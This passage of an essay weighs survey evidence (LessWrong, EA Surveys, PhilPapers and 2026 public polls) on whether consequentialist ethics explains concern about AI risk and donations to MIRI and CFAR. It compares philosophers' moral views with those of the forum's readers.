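The last row of the table is the most relevant to the charge against the AI safety field. Consequentialists were 2.7 times as likely as other respondents to have donated to the Singularity Institute or its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the AI risk organisation that Yudkowsky had helped to start. CFAR ran workshops on clear thinking.

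Since consequentialists were 62 per cent of the sample, about four in five of the LessWrong readers who donated to early AI risk work must have been consequentialists, a larger majority than on the forum as a whole. Still, 85 per cent of consequentialists gave nothing to that work.

The result for the Singularity Institute and CFAR is also the most statistically secure of the results on giving. Twenty tests on random data should produce about one p-value below .05, and the two readers ran more than twenty. The usual correction for twenty tests lowers the threshold to .0025. The results for the Singularity Institute and CFAR and for torture and dust specks are well below that. The results for vegetarianism, anti-ageing charities and gifts of $1,000 or more are not, although the result for gifts of $1,000 or more falls just below the threshold (p = .002) after adjustment for age, income and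 religiosity.

The second reader reasonably guessed that consequentialism mostly did not cause the donations. Consequentialists were more involved in LessWrong. They had read more of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays central to the forum, and had gone to more meetups. Deeply involved readers would be likely to give to the organisations their friends worked for. After the second reader controlled for involvement, the link between consequentialism and these donations was weaker and narrowly missed the conventional .05 threshold for significance (p = .053).

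This is weaker evidence against a causal link than it may seem. A p-value of .053 means that if there were no real link, chance would produce an association at least this strong about 5 per cent of the time, so the link may still exist. Controlling for involvement in the forum could also hide an effect of utilitarianism. Suppose a student reads Singer, becomes a utilitarian, finds LessWrong while looking for like-minded people, and a year later sends the Singularity Institute $50. Utilitarianism led to the donation through the student's involvement in the forum, so holding involvement constant would hide that effect. But if the student came to LessWrong for the Harry Potter fan fiction Yudkowsky was writing, and picked up both consequentialism and a worry about AI from the Sequences, then controlling for involvement is the right thing to do.

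Other answers make the second explanation more plausible. In the 2012 survey, consequentialists also gave higher odds to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, and to the idea that we live in a computer simulation. In the 2014 survey, belief in many-worlds correlated at 0.26 with agreement that MIRI's mission was important. No moral theory implies anything about quantum mechanics, but Yudkowsky argued for all of these beliefs, and people who found him convincing on one subject tended to find him convincing on the others.

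The 2011 data show a similar pattern. A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* combined respondents' points on the forum, their time there and how much of the Sequences they had read into one measure of involvement. Among 822 respondents, those who were more involved were more often consequentialists and more often named unfriendly AI as the catastrophe most likely to kill most of humanity.

Even so, in 2012 only 160 respondents picked unfriendly AI as the most likely such disaster, and engineered pandemics were the most common choice. The sample included 735 consequentialists, so at least 78 per cent of them did not pick AI. Consequentialism did not by itself make LessWrong readers see AI as the most probable danger, though a person who thinks pandemics are more likely can still give AI priority, perhaps because fewer people are working on it.

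Effective altruists also reported giving more to MIRI and CFAR in 2013, an average of $800 compared with $53 for other respondents. A few large gifts can greatly change such averages. In the 2012 data, a single reported gift of $110,000 accounts for more than a third of the average donation to the two organisations. That report is odd, because nobody in the same data reported giving more than $9,000 to charity in total. Nobody checked these reports against receipts.

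The figures also describe a small community that has since changed. In 2012 a reader who wanted to fund work on AI risk had few places to send the money, and the obvious one had close ties to the forum running the survey. The question also grouped two recipients together, so some of the "AI risk" donors may have been funding rationality workshops.

The 2017 Slate Star Codex survey would allow a better test. It asked respondents about their ethical views, how worried they were about superintelligent AI, which communities they belonged to and whether they had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a tenth of their income. The public data cover 5,048 people, many of whom had much weaker ties to Yudkowsky's circle than the LessWrong readers of 2012. If, among respondents who belong to neither LessWrong nor effective altruism, consequentialists worry more about AI than the rest, LessWrong's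 influence becomes a much less likely explanation for the link between consequentialism and worry about AI.

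## How academic philosophers and the public compare

Whether 62 or 81 per cent is an unusually high share of consequentialists depends on how common consequentialism is among other people. Academic philosophers make the best comparison because they know the theories well. The public is also a useful comparison because few people in it look utilitarian, yet most Americans now worry about AI.

### The PhilPapers surveys

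The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers have surveyed their profession twice through PhilPapers, an online philosophy index. In 2009, they received answers from 931 philosophers at 99 departments, most of them highly ranked. In 2020, they emailed a broader group of 7,685 philosophers, which included regular staff at philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes this second survey.

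Bourget and Chalmers had a list of everyone they invited, so they could compare respondents with non-respondents. Men were more likely to take part than women, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology more likely than ethicists. Correcting for gender and specialism lowers the figure for consequentialism by only about one percentage point. Respondents may still have differed from other philosophers in ways nobody could measure.

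The survey asked respondents which of deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics they favoured. They could "accept" a theory or "lean toward" it, and the results count both, so the consequentialists include people who only tentatively favour the view. About 15 per cent endorsed more than one theory, so there are two figures for each. The *inclusive* figure is the share who endorse the theory, whether or not they endorse another, and the *exclusive* figure is the share who endorse only that theory.

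| Philosophers in 2020 | Inclusive | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 644 (37.0%) | 436 (25.0%) |
| Deontology | 558 (32.1%) | 343 (19.7%) |
| Consequentialism | 532 (30.6%) | 373 (21.4%) |

The inclusive figures add up to almost 100 per cent, but they are not shares of a whole. Another 18.2 per cent gave some other answer, such as being undecided or holding that no single theory is right. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives a higher figure for "other", 33.8 per cent, because that figure also includes everyone who endorsed several theories.

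Some respondents complained that the answers offered often overlapped and left out some views. Bourget and Chalmers accept this in *Editors' thoughts*, and add that not everyone noticed they could combine answers or write in another. Some philosophers who appear to hold one theory may therefore hold a mixture.

Specialists in normative ethics, the field that studies these theories, were more likely than other philosophers to endorse deontology (48.7 per cent compared with 37.2 per cent, excluding "other" answers). Bourget and Chalmers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups for consequentialism.

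The main results from 2009 and 2020 are not comparable, because the second survey covered more departments and made it easier to endorse several theories. For a fairer comparison, Bourget and Chalmers looked at similar departments and measured the share of respondents who endorsed each theory alone. Consequentialism fell from 23.6 to 21.3 per cent and deontology from 25.9 to 22.5, while virtue ethics stayed at 18.2. Consequentialism fell mostly because fewer respondents chose a single theory. Among those who did, its share barely moved, from 35 to 34 per cent.

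Philosophers who took both surveys changed their minds more. Their support for consequentialism fell from 29.4 to 23.7 per cent, and their support for virtue ethics rose from 16.0 to 18.7 per cent. Among those who chose a single theory, the consequentialist share fell from 43 to 37.5 per cent. This was one of the larger shifts in a group whose views on most questions hardly changed.

### A common footing

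In the published figures, 80.7 per cent of effective altruists in 2019 were consequentialists, compared with 62.0 per cent of LessWrong respondents in 2012 and 21.4 per cent of philosophers in 2020. These figures are hard to compare directly because respondents had different ways of avoiding a choice. The 2019 EA Survey apparently offered only the three theories. The LessWrong survey offered "other", and 18 per cent chose it. A third of the philosophers endorsed several theories, gave another answer or had no settled view.

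The *three-theory share* removes this difference by expressing consequentialists as a percentage of only those who chose consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics. For philosophers, it is 373 out of 1,152 (373 + 343 + 436), or 32 per cent, using the exclusive figures. On LessWrong in 2012, it was 735 out of 951, or 77 per cent. The EA figure for 2019 stays at 81 per cent.

| Survey | Consequentialists, as published | Three-theory share |
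|---|---|---|
| EA Survey 2014 | 69% | 91% |
| EA Survey 2015 | 69% | 90% |
| EA Survey 2019 | 81% | 81% |
| LessWrong 2009 | 73% | 82% |
| LessWrong 2011 | 62% | 77% |
| LessWrong 2012 | 62% | 77% |
| LessWrong 2013 | 64% | 79% |
| LessWrong 2014 | 60% | 82% |
| LessWrong 2022 | 62% | 76% |
| Philosophers 2009 | 24% | 35% |
| Philosophers 2020 | 21% | 32% |

The gap between LessWrong in 2012 and the EA Survey of 2019 shrinks from 19 points to 3, so most of the original gap came from the answer options. The gap between LessWrong and the philosophers grows slightly, from 41 points to 45.

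LessWrong readers and effective altruists may differ somewhat. The EA Surveys of 2014 and 2015 give shares of about 90 per cent, mainly because only 5 per cent of effective altruists chose virtue ethics, compared with 14 per cent on LessWrong. The EA share may have been lower in 2019 because the answer options changed that year.

The gap with philosophers is too large to be a product of the method. The exclusive figures leave out philosophers who combine consequentialism with another view, but even if all 532 who endorsed it at all had chosen it as their only theory, their share would be only about 37 per cent. Self-selection is also an unlikely explanation. If LessWrong readers had the same mix of views as philosophers, a 77 per cent share would require consequentialists to be about seven times as likely as other readers to take the survey. For the 2019 EA Survey, the ratio would be nearly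 nine.

A scientific way of thinking might explain a little of the gap. Philosophers of science are more sympathetic to consequentialism than other philosophers, but the correlation is only 0.14, so the specialism accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation.

Training in ethics matters more, because it affects what people mean by their answers. Only 44 of the 1,785 philosophers skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with the issue. A LessWrong reader who ticks "consequentialism" may mean only that consequences matter a great deal, which most deontologists also believe. A philosopher with the same opinion would know that it fits several theories. Some of the 45-point gap may therefore come from how the two groups use the word.

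The philosophers' survey also had no separate option for utilitarianism. In Kahane and colleagues' small, unrepresentative sample, 19 of the 36 consequentialists were utilitarians. If the same proportion held among consequentialists across the profession, about 11 per cent of philosophers would accept only utilitarianism, compared with 56 per cent of effective altruists in 2015. Doubling the estimate for philosophers would still leave a wide gap.

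### What philosophers would do, and what they do

Academic philosophers were more willing to divert the trolley than to push a stranger in front of it. In the switch version, 63.4 per cent thought one ought to divert the trolley and 13.3 per cent thought one ought not to. In the footbridge version, 22.0 per cent would push the stranger, 56.0 per cent would not, and the rest gave other answers.

In the PhilPapers survey, willingness to push correlates with consequentialism at 0.42. 230 of the 482 philosophers who accepted consequentialism would push (48 per cent), compared with 115 of the 845 who rejected it (14 per cent). Some consequentialists who refuse to push may think that a readiness to kill bystanders does more harm than good over a lifetime, so the best policy is never to do it. Others may find the push unacceptable and tolerate the inconsistency.

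Even among academic philosophers, who know what consequentialism implies, we can't tell from the label "consequentialist" whether someone accepts instrumental harm in its best-known example. This is relevant to critics' fear that utilitarians will harm some people to help others.

The order of the questions also affected the answers. Of the philosophers who refused to push and gave a definite answer about the switch, 83.6 per cent would divert the trolley if asked about the switch first, but only 67.1 per cent if asked about the footbridge first. Some became less willing to divert the trolley after refusing to push someone to his death. A philosopher's theory doesn't change in the few minutes between two questions, so something else must be influencing these judgements.

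Studying ethics seems to affect people's opinions more than their conduct. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some answers against direct measures of behaviour. The ethicists held stricter views on some matters, such as vegetarianism and charity, but did not behave significantly better than the other groups on any of them.

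That comparison is between professions, so it doesn't show whether consequentialist professors donate more than deontologist professors, which is the question closest to the LessWrong data on donations. It does make it less surprising that LessWrong's consequentialists mostly ate meat and gave modestly. If a career spent on ethics has no visible effect on behaviour, choosing consequentialism on a survey is unlikely to be a sign that someone makes great sacrifices.

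### Does disagreement with philosophers count against the field?

A critic could argue from these figures that effective altruists are wrong about ethics. Philosophers have spent years studying the arguments for and against consequentialism, and two thirds of those who chose a single theory chose a different one. If most doctors who had studied a treatment advised against it, a community where four out of five people took it would have reason to worry. The specialists' sympathy for deontology makes the critic's case look stronger.

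The comparison with doctors is flawed because philosophers who reject one moral theory, unlike doctors who reject one treatment, don't usually agree on another. Virtue ethics was the most popular theory, yet three quarters of philosophers did not endorse it exclusively. If failing to win over most philosophers showed that a theory was false, all three theories would be false, and the objection would apply to deontologists as much as to effective altruists.

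Specialist opinion is also hard to interpret, because people choose their specialisms. Excluding "other" answers, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion believe in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Perhaps the specialists know better arguments, but believers are also more likely to take up the subject. Bourget and Chalmers note that their data cannot show whether specialising changes people's views or their views lead them to specialise. They don't claim that the survey is a guide to the truth, since it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

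Effective altruism probably attracts people in a similar way. A movement for doing the most good will appeal to people who already think outcomes matter most, so we should expect a high share of consequentialists whether or not consequentialism is true.

Some LessWrong users would give philosophers' opinions much less weight. In the discussion of the forum post *2020 philpapers survey results*, one user pointed to philosophers who think the present moment is objectively special, which the user considered plainly at odds with special relativity. The user suggested that if philosophers can be so wrong about time, their views on other questions deserve little deference. Another user replied that philosophers who work on time know the argument from relativity and have answered it, and that the critic had not read their answers.

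The reply is also the better guide to ethics. Moral philosophers who reject utilitarianism know the arguments of Bentham and Singer, and many have written responses to them. A forum reader who has seen only the arguments for utilitarianism is poorly placed to dismiss those responses. The disagreement gives effective altruists a good reason to be less confident in consequentialism, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. The staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism who called themselves fans of moral uncertainty have already accepted something like this.

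Philosophers disagree about moral theory but largely agree on some practical questions. In the survey, 75 per cent think capital punishment is impermissible, and 82 per cent think abortion in the first trimester is permissible. Philosophers who doubt a moral theory can still accept some of its supporters' practical conclusions. The survey had no question about how much priority AI risk deserves, so a critic can cite it against consequentialism but not as evidence that philosophers reject the concern about AI.

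### The public's concern about AI

Concern about AI is now common far outside these communities. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites this result alongside five other American surveys, run by different pollsters with different questions. All five found more negative than positive views of AI. Roser left out polls of people who sign up to answer surveys, because these can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while a survey with a random sample found 3 per cent. The surveys of effective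 altruists and LessWrong readers also rely on volunteers, so the evidence about the public's worries is in this respect better than the evidence about the field's moral views.

These figures suggest that people can worry about AI without having a utilitarian outlook. Only about one in twenty members of the public tested by Kahane and colleagues looked utilitarian overall. If the same is true of Americans in general, such people would make up only about 7 per cent of Americans concerned about AI, even if all of them were concerned.

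Ordinary moral thinking seems to draw on several theories at once. Dinkel and Lingwall (2026) gave almost 1,000 workers dilemmas whose possible responses differed in legality and in how well they fit four ethical outlooks, including utilitarianism, a form of deontology and virtue ethics. All four outlooks influenced the workers' choices, but legality had the most influence. Someone who thinks this way can have many reasons to object to a technology that might kill everyone.

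Recent changes in opinion also suggest that factors other than moral theory affect how much people worry about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023 this concern has risen from 42 to 61 per cent among American liberals, while among conservatives it has gone from 45 to 44 per cent. Politics and the news are more plausible explanations for the rise, because so many liberals are unlikely to have adopted a new moral theory in about three years.

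However, Crary and Torres object to putting the risk of extinction ahead of problems such as global poverty, and a person can be "somewhat concerned" about AI without doing that. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easy to agree with. The poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, yet 52 per cent said they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and only 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

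In the same poll, 86 per cent of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But accepting slower AI progress is different from giving up money that could have bought malaria nets, and respondents did not have to choose between AI safety and reducing poverty.

The poll also had no questions about moral theory, so it cannot show whether utilitarians worry more than other people, or why anyone worries. One respondent may fear for her grandchildren, and another may be thinking of the trillions of people who would never be born. Both would say they were very concerned, but only the second relies on the kind of reasoning that Crary and Torres reject.
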